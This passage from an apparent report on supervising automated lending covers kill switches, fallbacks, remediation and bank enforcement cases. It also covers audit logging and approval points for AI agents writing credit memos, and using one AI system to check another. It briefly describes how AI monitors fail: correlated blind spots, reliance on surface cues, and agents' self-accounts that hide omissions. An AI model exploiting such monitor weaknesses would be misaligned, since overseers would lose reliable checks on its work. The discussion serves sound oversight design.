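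| Send a segment to manual review | Supervisor | Same day | Staff time, slower answers | Definition of the segment, each reviewer's decision |
| Move a cut-off | Head of credit risk | Same day, after a test on past cases | Lost profit or more defaults | Old and new value, test results by group |
| Switch off an input | Head of credit risk, with the independent risk staff | A day if the lender has tested it before | Less accurate scores | The input and the value that replaces it |
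| Return to an earlier model | Head of credit risk, with the independent risk staff | Hours if the old model is ready, otherwise weeks | Loss of later improvements | Both version numbers, time of the switch |
| Suspend the system | Named executive outside sales, or a deputy | Minutes, plus the time to start the fallback | A backlog and lost business | Trigger, time, unfinished cases, conditions for restarting |

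The best choice is usually the narrowest one that covers every case the fault affects. An **override** helps one of the roughly 100 parents a month whose income the system reads as zero. The others get help only if a reviewer happens to notice the error in their case. **Holding a batch** keeps decisions from reaching customers while someone examines them. The supervisor can hold only the refusals, since this fault doesn't cause wrong approvals.

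**Sending a segment to manual review** would take about 25 hours a month for 100 parents if each review takes 15 minutes. The system needs data that identifies the segment. If it has no field for parental leave, the supervisor can send every application with a recorded income of zero to a reviewer, which would also have included the application from the man with the severance payment.

**Switching off an input** is a poor remedy here, because income is one of the most useful facts about the other applicants. It works better for less important inputs. Suppose a new credit provider's marketing has added an enquiry to everyone's file. The lender could set the number of enquiries to the same value for all applicants until it has rebuilt the model. Scores would return roughly to their old level, but the model could no longer identify people who had applied to many lenders.

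Returning to an earlier model corrects a fault in the new model but not in the data. The old model would also read the parents' income as zero, so the lender has to bring back the old form instead. Suspending the system would stop 10,000 applications a month to protect 100 of them.

**Moving a cut-off** would not help these parents, and it can create a disparity between groups. Suppose arrears are rising, and a lender lowers the highest default risk it accepts from 9% to 6%. Of 1,000 applicants over 30, 800 pass the old limit and 700 pass the new one. Of 1,000 applicants under 30, 700 pass the old limit but only 450 pass the new one, because many have short credit histories and sit just inside the old limit. The younger group's approval rate falls from 88% of the older group's to 64%. If the model overstates the risk of short histories, as it did for the engineer, many of those 250 extra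 refusals also cost the lender money. The lender can detect the disparity in advance by applying the new cut-off to last month's applications and comparing the groups' approval rates.

### How many applicants a delay affects

Suppose a lender makes 500 automated decisions every day, and a fault causes it to wrongly refuse an extra 4% of applicants, or 20 a day. If the fault begins just after the weekly dashboard report, nobody sees it for seven days, and the investigation takes another three. By the time the supervisor stops the refusals, the fault has affected 10 × 20 = 200 applicants. With daily alerts, the supervisor could stop them after four days instead of ten, and the fault would affect 80 applicants.

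The figure of 80 is optimistic because it depends on the alert going off on the first day. If the lender normally refuses 200 of its 500 applicants, chance alone often moves that number by 10 or more, so a rise of 20 doesn't stand out much. An alert that gives a false alarm on one fault-free day in 20 would catch this fault on its first day only a little more than half the time. Over a full week the 140 extra refusals would be unmistakable, so a lender needs weekly totals as well as daily alerts.

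Most of the remaining delay comes from the investigation, during which 60 of the 80 wrong refusals go out. If the supervisor instead holds all refusals as soon as the alert goes off and then looks for the cause, only the first day's 20 go out. Over the next three days the lender holds about 660 refusals. The fault caused 60 of them, and the other 600 are correct but reach applicants up to three days late. That delay is acceptable for most loans, even if some of the alerts turn out to be false, but holding refusals would not work for card payments.

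### What must exist before a stop can work

A kill switch is a control that shuts down an AI system. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that it works only if a clear owner can take the model offline, clear conditions trigger that decision, and someone is responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They also want a plan for carrying on without the model, because the kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system for fear of stopping essential work. Both authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, so they have an interest in finding banks unprepared, but their requirements are sensible.

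The **fallback** can be manual processing, a set of simple rules, a reduced service or another model. It can easily be worse than the system it replaces. Suppose the model normally gets 25 of its 500 daily decisions wrong, and a fault raises this to 45. If the fallback is an old scorecard that gets 12% wrong, suspending the model raises errors to 60 a day. People can also do worse than the model. At the Chinese microlender described earlier, loan officers deciding alone had about twice the AI's default rate.

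The lender has to consider who the errors affect as well as how many there are. If all 20 extra errors affect parents on leave, the lender may have to stop those refusals even if the fallback makes more mistakes overall, because the law may forbid the pattern. This is another reason to prefer a narrow intervention, such as moving only the affected segment to the fallback. To compare the options, the lender has to test the fallback on past cases before needing it, and repeat the test when the model or the applicants change.

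**Trained staff** are the next limit. Reviewing 500 files a day at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, or about 18 people. A lender that normally refers 8% of its files to staff, who spend half an hour on each, employs three. Even if those three cut their time to 15 minutes a file, they can handle 84 a day, and about 2,000 applicants are waiting after five days. The lender can prepare by training branch staff to help, or by letting a simple scorecard approve the clearest cases. It should also practise switching to manual review on a quiet day, since people who haven't decided a loan without the model for two years will be slow.

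**Vendor cooperation** matters because many banks buy their AI. A named owner inside the bank has no real power over a model another company runs unless the contract grants it. Duffus and May recommend terms that require the vendor to report incidents promptly, explain the model and its data, pass on complaints that suggest a fault, and announce changes to the model. Older software contracts typically lack these terms. A lender that wants to return to an earlier version should also make sure the vendor keeps one. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), the lawyer Peter Idziak explains to mortgage brokers that buying the model does not transfer the blame.

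Last, the supervisor needs **authority that does not depend on revenue**. Suppose the lender approves 300 loans a day with an average default risk of 4%. With the earlier figures of €500 profit on a repaid loan and €5,000 loss on a default, each approval is worth €280 on average. A full stop would therefore cost €84,000 a day if the customers went elsewhere. The 20 wrong refusals cost €10,000 a day in lost profit, but that loss appears in no report. A head of lending with a sales target will almost certainly keep the system running, and a junior supervisor who reports to them won't dare to stop it.

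The power to stop the system should therefore belong to someone in risk management whose pay doesn't depend on the volume of loans. Duffus and May prefer one person to a committee, which tends to stall when speed matters. Written triggers also help. If the rule is to hold refusals whenever a tracked group's approval rate halves in a day, the supervisor only has to follow it, and nobody can fairly blame them for a false alarm. Restarting should be harder than stopping. Before restarting, the lender should show that the repaired system decides the affected cases correctly.

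### What US examiners asked in 2026

In June 2026, Reuters reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about these controls in routine bank examinations. The report, carried by The Standard as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, cited three unnamed sources who said that examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. Examiners also asked whether firms had kill switches, who had the authority to intervene, and what contingency plans firms had for failures. One source said they also asked whether banks had a way to leave a vendor after a safety breach.

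In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The examiners were gathering information and had not yet told banks what to build. The account rests on three sources, since the OCC did not respond to Reuters and the Fed declined to comment. By October, the main worries were cyberattacks and rogue agents that could destabilise markets. A bank could prepare well for those dangers and still be unable to hold back a day's loan refusals.

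The OCC's November framework creates no obligation for banks, but it gives a better idea of what an examiner may look for. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document the circumstances that require human review or suspension of a system. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may also test how it would contain a failure, suspend the system, continue without it, recover and compensate customers. The framework bases risk on what a system can do rather than how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). By that reasoning, an old scorecard that refuses loans by itself needs a stop control as much as a new machine-learning model does.

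It is unclear how many banks have such a control. In a survey of 230 US bankers published by Wolters Kluwer (2026), 37.83% felt least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators, and 34.35% felt least prepared on kill-switch protocols. Crosman (2026) covered the survey in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, a headline that is easy to misread because the 72% is the sum of the two groups. About 79 bankers considered shutdown their institution's weakest point, but their banks may still have a kill switch, even if it is a weak one. Those who chose reporting may work at banks with excellent kill switches. In the same survey, 27.19% named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety, which fits the problem of staff being afraid to use a kill switch.

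### Two banks that corrected a fault years late

Regulators' findings on two banks show that faults can last a long time. Both were ordinary software errors, not machine learning errors, and neither regulator mentions a suspension.

The first comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to its *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo used faulty formulas from at least 2011 to April 2018 to decide whether to offer mortgage borrowers a loan modification, which changes the terms of the loan. The formulas overstated lawyers' fees, so the bank sometimes turned down people who qualified. Wells Fargo noticed the error in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that no one had been denied a modification because of it. The bank also tried to correct the fees, but in March 2018 it discovered that the correction had failed and that it was still wrongly turning borrowers down.

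Wells Fargo agreed to pay about $77.2 million for some 3,200 accounts, an average of roughly $24,000 per account. Some of the borrowers had lost their homes. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The CFPB says in its press summary that the bank knew of the problem for years before addressing it. According to the order, the bank believed the error was harmless. A simple test would probably have shown otherwise. In 2013 the bank could have recalculated its past refusals with the right fees and counted how many changed, then done the same with new refusals after the correction.

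The same order describes how Wells Fargo responded much too broadly to suspected fraud. Until October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. If the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average. Employee review did not prevent this harm, and Wells Fargo agreed to pay more than $160 million to over a million people. The bank has since used narrower measures where suitable, such as holding only the suspect deposit, and the order now requires them when they are reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

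The second case concerns bad approvals in Australia. *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), a statement by the country's financial regulator, ASIC, describes an error in the calculator that Commonwealth Bank used to assess overdraft applications. Between July 2011 and September 2015, the calculator replaced some customers' housing costs with zero and their living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower. The bank approved 9,577 people it would otherwise have refused and gave another 1,152 too high a limit. It found the error in an internal review and reported it after ASIC had looked into its lending. The bank paid the penalties, which is not an admission of guilt.

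Commonwealth Bank (2016) said the error affected fewer than 2% of its overdraft customers. A fault that small could easily go unnoticed in an overall approval rate. But some of the affected customers had declared expenses greater than their income. A daily count of approvals where expenses exceed income should be zero or close to it, so even a handful would have been a reason to investigate.

Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case is a model that makes slightly wrong decisions for months without anyone noticing, and that this is a monitoring failure a kill switch can't solve. The cases of the two banks support this argument. Commonwealth Bank didn't know it had anything to stop, and Wells Fargo thought it had already fixed the fault.

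### Putting past decisions right

Most interventions affect only later decisions, so the lender still has to help the applicants the fault has already hurt. In the weekly dashboard example, the fault hurt 200 applicants among the 5,000 decisions made over ten days.

To find the wrong decisions, the lender first works out when the fault began, which may be long before the alert. It then reruns all 5,000 decisions through the corrected system and lists those that change. It should include approvals, in case some of those were wrong too. This requires a stored copy of each applicant's inputs, the model version and the cut-off at the time. If the fault corrupted an input, for example by recording an applicant's income as zero, rerunning the decision is not enough because the stored figure is still wrong. Staff then have to take the true figure from the payslip or ask the applicant.

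Next, the lender decides the cases again. At half an hour each, 200 files take 100 hours, which five reviewers can finish in three days. The fairest starting point is what the lender would have decided at the time, on the terms it then offered. The reviewer should also check that the applicant can still afford the loan, since some may have lost their jobs or borrowed elsewhere. Bad approvals need a different remedy, because the customer has already spent the money. Commonwealth Bank, for example, wrote off about A$2.5 million in overdraft balances.

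**Correcting records** prevents the same error from hurting the applicant again. Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead and, between July 2013 and September 2018, failed to assess them for certain loan modifications. A lender should correct its own files, any data it has sent to a credit bureau, and the data it will use to train the next model. Otherwise the next model may repeat the old one's mistakes.

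Finally, the lender has to **notify** the applicants. It should write to explain what went wrong, give the new decision and tell them how to claim for losses. It should not just invite them to apply again, because many will have given up or will expect another refusal. A new approval comes too late for some applicants, such as a buyer who has lost the house to someone else, and the lender may owe them money instead.

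How quickly a firm corrects an error can also affect its penalty. In a separate case, Commonwealth Bank overcharged customers more than A$2 million in interest after failing to resolve an error it had identified. ASIC (2021) reports that the judge rejected the bank's claim to have acted quickly and treated its delay in compensating customers as an aggravating factor when setting the penalty.

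## Overseeing AI agents that act in several steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools and taking actions by itself. In lending, it might gather an applicant's documents, query databases, write a credit memo (the summary a loan officer reads before deciding) and prepare or send an offer. The agent chooses some of these steps as it goes, so it may run different searches for two similar applicants. A lender can rerun a past decision fairly easily when a model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one score, but it cannot reconstruct an agent's decision without a record of what the agent did.

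### How an error gets into a credit memo

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for €80,000 over five years to equip a second shop. The new loan would cost it €19,000 a year. Under the bank's policy, the cash a business earns before loan payments must be at least 1.25 times those payments, a ratio called coverage. An agent prepares the file:

| Step | What the agent did | Source or tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collected the accounts and six months of bank statements | Upload page |
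| 2 | Read the yearly cash before loan payments: €60,000 | Accounts |
| 3 | Searched for debts under the company's name: one loan, €18,000 a year | Credit register |
| 4 | Found the minimum coverage: 1.25 | Lending policy |
| 5 | Calculated 60,000 ÷ (18,000 + 19,000) = 1.62 | Calculator |
| 6 | Wrote a memo recommending approval | Language model |
| 7 | Drafted an offer for €80,000 | Loan system |

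The memo is well written, and every figure in it matches a source. But the owner bought the delivery vans with a loan in her own name, which the bakery repays at €1,250 a month. The agent searched only for the company, so it missed this debt. With the extra €15,000 a year, coverage is 60,000 ÷ 52,000 = 1.15, and the application fails the policy.

The reviewer of the nurse's application could catch the wrong income by comparing the figure on the screen with the payslip. The bakery's memo contains no wrong figure, so someone has to notice six equal payments in the bank statements and work out what they are. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes the same weakness in insurance, where a single language model that works directly from the application and the rule book may miss a violation when it has to derive the decisive fact from several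 others.

More steps also mean more chances for error. If each of the seven steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 13% of files contain at least one error. An early error carries into later steps. The incomplete search in step 3 made the result of step 5 wrong, although the arithmetic was correct.

### What the supervisor needs to see

The record of each step should contain the time, the tool, the exact query, the result (even if empty) and any action taken. It should also identify the earlier steps whose results the agent used. Darapaneni and colleagues call the full chain from source data to action "decision–action lineage", with one entry for every handoff between agents.

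The links between log entries matter as much as the entries themselves. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a mortgage application that passes through four agents, which assess debt, verify income, value the property and make the underwriting decision. Each agent keeps a thorough log, but in a separate database, and nothing connects one agent's finding to the next agent's use of it. An auditor would have no reliable way to trace a wrong income figure through the logs. A shared case number and a pointer to the earlier entry would solve most of this problem.

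The software that runs the searches should write the record, and the agent should have no way to edit it. If the agent describes its own work, it may write "searched for existing debts", which is true of the bakery but hides the problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey about trading agents, recommends checking an agent's own account against the records.

A good record also helps the bank find other affected customers. Once a reviewer discovers the van loan, the supervisor can list every memo for which the agent searched only a company name. If that applies to 400 of the past year's 1,000 memos, staff can repeat only those 400 searches.

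Nobody will read all 7,000 entries behind those memos, so the reviewer and the supervisor need different views of them. The reviewer should see, next to the memo, which searches the agent ran and which documents it collected but did not use. The supervisor needs figures across all files, such as the share in which a debt search returned nothing and the share in which the agent never opened the bank statements. A sudden rise in either share after a software update is a reason to investigate.

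### Where to place the approval

Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks should look beyond an agent's capabilities and establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system may read, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. An agent that can read a file in the loan system should not automatically be able to release a loan.

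Approval **before data access** protects privacy. If the agent reads the account of the owner's husband without good reason, a later approval step cannot undo that. Asking a person about every query would be very slow, so a bank can approve a standing list of databases and require a person's approval only for anything outside it. But if the list covers company records and not the owner's, the agent will miss every van loan of this kind. The bank should therefore ask the owner at this point for permission to search her credit record.

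Approval **before the decision** gives a reviewer the best chance of catching the bakery error. The reviewer has to check the bank statements and the list of searches, because the memo alone looks fine. The mistake is still easy to correct at this stage. With the van loan included, the policy allows €15,000 a year in new payments, enough for a loan of about €63,000, so the bakery may still get most of what it asked for.

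Approval **before the bank moves money or tells a customer its decision** catches a different kind of error, where the action doesn't match what the reviewer approved. The agent drafted the €80,000 offer in step 7, before the reviewer corrected the memo. If nobody updates the draft, the bakery receives an offer the bank didn't approve. Software can compare the amount, account and terms with the approved version, and a person can look at any mismatch. An approval should also lapse if the agent changes the memo afterwards.

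Refusals need this last check too. If a bank required human approval only for payments, its agent would send refusals without review, because a refusal moves no money. As with scoring models, the bank would then catch more bad approvals than wrong refusals.

Requiring approval at every step probably isn't safer than requiring it once, before the decision. A reviewer with 20 minutes per file would have less than three minutes for each of the seven steps, and would spend much of the time checking routine calculations. The 20 minutes would be better spent on one thorough review before the decision, with automatic checks before and after it.

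### How far banks let agents go

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that acted broadly on their own.

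These firms include insurers and investment companies, so the figures cover more than lending. The figure closest to lending is for sensitive tasks, such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. No more than 9% of the firms used agents for these tasks or planned to within a year.

CIO Dive reports that in a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two studies covered different firms, but the gap is probably due mainly to different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that files documents by itself under fixed rules may count as autonomous in one survey and as rule-bound in the other.

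"Adoption" is used just as loosely. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Among traditional institutions, the share was 45%. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites a survey in which 18% of banking leaders reported active deployment and 33% reported pilots. SoundHound AI, which sells AI products, commissioned that survey, so the low figure for active deployment is more credible than a high one would have been.

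Banks' own announcements are mostly about speed. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that an American bank cut eight to ten hours of work to less than one by using agents for compliance reviews of small-business loans under a government programme. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that another American bank closed "select" commercial loans in seven days in a pilot, compared with a typical 30 to 60, and is now extending the process. If the bank selected simple loans for the pilot, some of them would have closed quickly anyway. Neither figure measures errors in the files or how well the loans performed.

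These sources suggest that in 2026 agents commonly prepare lending work and rarely make the final decision. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* also finds that early agents in lending work mostly in the middle and back office. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent in the bakery case also only prepared a file. A credit officer who relies on its memo will approve the wrong amount, even though the bank can truthfully report that a person made the decision.

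Firms' use of AI has grown faster than their controls over it. In the British survey, 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Outside companies supplied 53% of the systems that British firms considered highly material, so many banks will need a contract that entitles them to the agent's full record.

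Regulators have been slow to issue guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that US regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive rules. Since then, the OCC has issued its November framework, and the FCA has set out expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

### Tests of agents that assess credit

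*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype with unusually clear boundaries, in which a person makes the lending decision. A routing component sends each request to a specialised part. One part predicts default from 18 facts about the borrower and the loan, and another explains the prediction with SHAP. A third finds passages in the lending policy, and a fourth answers numerical questions from a database it can read but not change. The final package keeps model outputs, policy passages and database results separate, so a reviewer can tell where each came from.

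| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default prediction | 56,311 loans from 2018 | 65% classified correctly |
| Policy search | 28 questions about one document | Right section ranked first for 26 |
| Database queries | 6 questions | All 6 correct |
| Routing | 45 requests | 43 sent to the right part |
| Complete package | 1 applicant | All parts present |

The prediction test is large, but its result is modest. The model flagged about a third of the borrowers who repaid and missed about a third of those who defaulted. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for 84% of the loans but would have caught no defaults.

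The tests of the agent's other parts are too small to show much about how reliable those parts are. A query component that fails a quarter of the time would still answer all six test questions correctly about 18% of the time. The test of the complete package checked that the evidence was present and correctly connected for one applicant, and Tiwari acknowledges that this does not show how reliable the workflow is across many applicants.

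The CredWise test also left out the step at which the bakery's agent failed. The system used tidy historical records from Lending Club, an American online lender, and did not have to find documents or decide which names to search. If a debt was missing from a record, no part of the system would look for it. The records also covered only loans that Lending Club had issued, so the test did not cover people the lender refused. Most importantly for oversight, Tiwari reports no experiment with human reviewers, so there is no measure of whether keeping the types of evidence separate helps them, though it should.

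*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) is closer to the bakery's case because it tested language models as support for small-business loan underwriters. It compared five models on 8,400 financial reports, and three experts judged the decisions and explanations for 70 samples over three rounds of improvement. The reports averaged 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, while a real loan file can run to hundreds of pages.

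The paper also proposes accepting a model's output when two measures of its uncertainty are below set limits. This could help a bank refer doubtful cases to a person. It would not have helped with the bakery, because nothing about coverage of 1.62 against a minimum of 1.25 would have raised the model's uncertainty. A more useful test for a lender would give an agent complete files, some with a debt missing from the obvious place, and measure how many of the resulting errors the reviewers correct.

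### Using one AI system to check another

The main advantage of a second AI system is that it can check more of the agents' work than human reviewers can. Suppose agents write 1,000 memos a month, 100 of which contain a serious error, and reviewers have time to check 50 thoroughly. If they pick the 50 at random and catch 80% of the errors in them, they will correct about four of the 100.

Now suppose a checking system reads all 1,000 memos. It correctly flags 60 of the 100 bad ones and mistakenly flags 45 (5%) of the 900 good ones. The reviewers examine these 105 memos and, still correcting 80% of the bad ones they see, fix 48 errors. That is twelve times as many as before, for about twice the work.

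The bank can add a second checker to catch some of the other 40 errors. If it also catches 60% and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, only 16 of the 100 errors escape both. If it uses the same underlying model, instructions and documents, it may miss exactly the same 40. Real systems will usually fall somewhere in between, and a bank cannot tell where from each checker's accuracy alone. It has to test both checkers on the same faulty memos and count the errors that both miss.

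In the bakery example, a checker that receives only the memo will calculate 1.62 again and approve. A checker that repeats the search under the company's name will also approve, even if a different vendor built it. To catch the error, a checker has to use different evidence, for example by comparing regular payments in the bank statements with the list of known debts. Ordinary software can do much of this without a language model.

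CredWise also relied on another party's judgement, though less obviously. Its most influential input was the interest rate, which Lending Club had set partly according to its own view of the borrower's risk. If a bank used such a model to check the lender that set the rate, the model's assessment would partly repeat the lender's.

Agreement between AI systems is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Tiwari cites an earlier study in which language models used as judges did not necessarily agree with human ratings, even when their own judgments were highly consistent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites another experiment in which AI monitors could rely on surface cues. In lending, such a monitor might pass a memo because it has the usual headings and a confident tone.

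The survey proposes a division of work that addresses some of these problems. Ordinary software, which gives the same result every time, produces the evidence from records that nobody can alter. A language model sorts the evidence and drafts findings. A person then checks the cited records before signing off the findings, since a convincing audit summary can mislead as easily as a convincing credit memo. The survey also suggests comparing the language model's findings with those of the software alone, which would show what the bank gains by paying for the model. If the software already catches 55 of the 60 errors, the model can add at most five.

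Reviewers should also keep checking some of the memos that the checker passed. In the example, 40 of the 895 passed memos are wrong, so a random sample of 50 will contain at least one error about nine times in ten. Reviewers should work from the original documents and should not know which memos passed, because they may look less carefully at those memos and overlook the errors the checker missed.

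## Whether human review improves credit and advice decisions

The examples so far assumed how often reviewers catch an AI's errors and how often they wrongly change its correct decisions. Several studies show what happened when real underwriters, loan officers and bankers made such decisions, but their designs differ. In some, a person and a machine decide separately, while in others a person sees the machine's recommendation and has the final say. One experiment gave some lenders more freedom than others to depart from the machine's recommendation.

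A bank deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer. People can be worse than the machine at deciding loans and still be useful for checking its decisions, because noticing that a payslip contradicts the file takes less skill than estimating default risk.

### Underwriters against an algorithm

The strongest comparison of people and machines comes from a randomised experiment on American car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than those of human underwriters, the employees who assess applications and set the terms.

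Conference slides by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) describe a large lender that, from 2013, randomly sent each application to an underwriter or an algorithm with equal probability. About two million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. The borrowers mostly had weak credit and paid about 19% interest. Underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the money invested, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The algorithm's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, even though their interest rate was 0.44 points higher.

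The algorithm was simple. According to the study's online appendix, by Jansen and colleagues, it was a regression equation that estimated default risk from facts about the borrower. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing, and underwriters with the same equation might have performed closer to the algorithm.

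On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The researchers called a loan complex if default predictions for similar loans tend to be far off. The result suggests that people may do worst on the hardest cases, which are the ones some lenders send to them.

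Underwriters also had a reason to make bad loans. The lender competed for loans, and its rules required a higher interest rate for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business therefore preferred risky borrowers just below that limit, such as someone borrowing $24,900 against a $20,000 car. Among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower for the algorithm's loans than for the underwriters'.

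In a conference discussion of the study, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the poor results on them could reflect incentives as much as ability. Indarte suggests checking whether underwriters clustered complex loans below the 125% limit more than simple ones. The answer matters for oversight because a bank can change reviewers' pay far more easily than their ability to predict defaults.

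The experiment followed only the roughly 7% of applications that became loans. Nobody knows how the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers could not count wrong refusals. They also had to estimate the remaining payments on the roughly 41% of loans that were still running at the end. That probably matters little, because the profit gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points, among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed. But the underwriters worked without seeing the algorithm's answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

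### When conditions change suddenly

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested how well automated decisions perform in a crisis, using American car loans made before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders had bundled the loans and sold them to investors, and the data recorded whether each decision was automated.

Lenders normally automate decisions on their safer applicants, so simply comparing automated decisions with human ones would make automation look better than it is. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumped. In a hypothetical case, a lender might automate 40% of decisions for applicants who score 719 and 60% for those who score 721. These applicants are almost identical, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from how the lender made the decisions.

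Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and underwriter-approved loans before the pandemic, but afterwards the automated loans defaulted more often. These findings don't contradict the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, because the jumps in automation occurred at fairly high credit scores, where people and the algorithm also performed alike in that experiment.

Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. The fully automated ones again did worse after the pandemic began, mainly with borrowers who had low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways.

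Underwriters responded to the pandemic by approving smaller loans with shorter terms. They could also guess that a restaurant worker might soon lose their job, which no model trained on earlier years would have predicted. But a supervisor could have capped loan sizes in the automated system without waiting for a new model. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because lenders were slow to intervene in their systems, not because every file needed a reviewer. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the defaults.

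Lenders with both methods sent only a few more applications to human underwriters, partly because the underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow. A lender that suspends its model faces the same staffing limits.

### Loan officers with the final say

The most detailed study of people working with an AI, by Chen and colleagues, covers a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers decided applications alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI then decided every application until mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the final decision.

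The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. It also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which facts outside the usual data probably matter more. The study doesn't compare profits across the three periods, so bringing the officers back doesn't show that the AI had done badly alone.

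The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each case at random to an officer, who spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the colleague who took the application. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
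| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Officers' changes increased profit by an average of 1,044 yuan per loan, or 8.6%, although they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The average gain came mainly from lending more. Officers raised the average credit limit by 27%, so profit per yuan of credit limit fell from about 9.5% to 8.1%. The calculation leaves out the officers' pay, including pay for the time they spent on applications they refused.

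The AI's profit is hypothetical, because an officer made the final decision on every loan in the 2024 sample. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower offered half the credit would have drawn half as much and been equally likely to default. The estimate also depends heavily on how it treats refusals, because the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. For those loans, the calculation assumes that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, but it still uses the actual borrower's repayment record. As a result, when the AI recommended refusing a borrower who later defaulted, the estimate does not count the avoided default as a benefit of using the AI.

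Few borrowers defaulted, so the study could not test whether officers prevented defaults. One reason so few defaulted is the company's debt collection, which may include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates. A profitable loan can therefore still have been a bad idea for the borrower.

The study is more informative about when officers helped. The next table compares their contribution to profit on some loans with their contribution on others, in percentage points of the amount lent. A difference of 0.46 means 460 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

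| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
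| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Decision fell around a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
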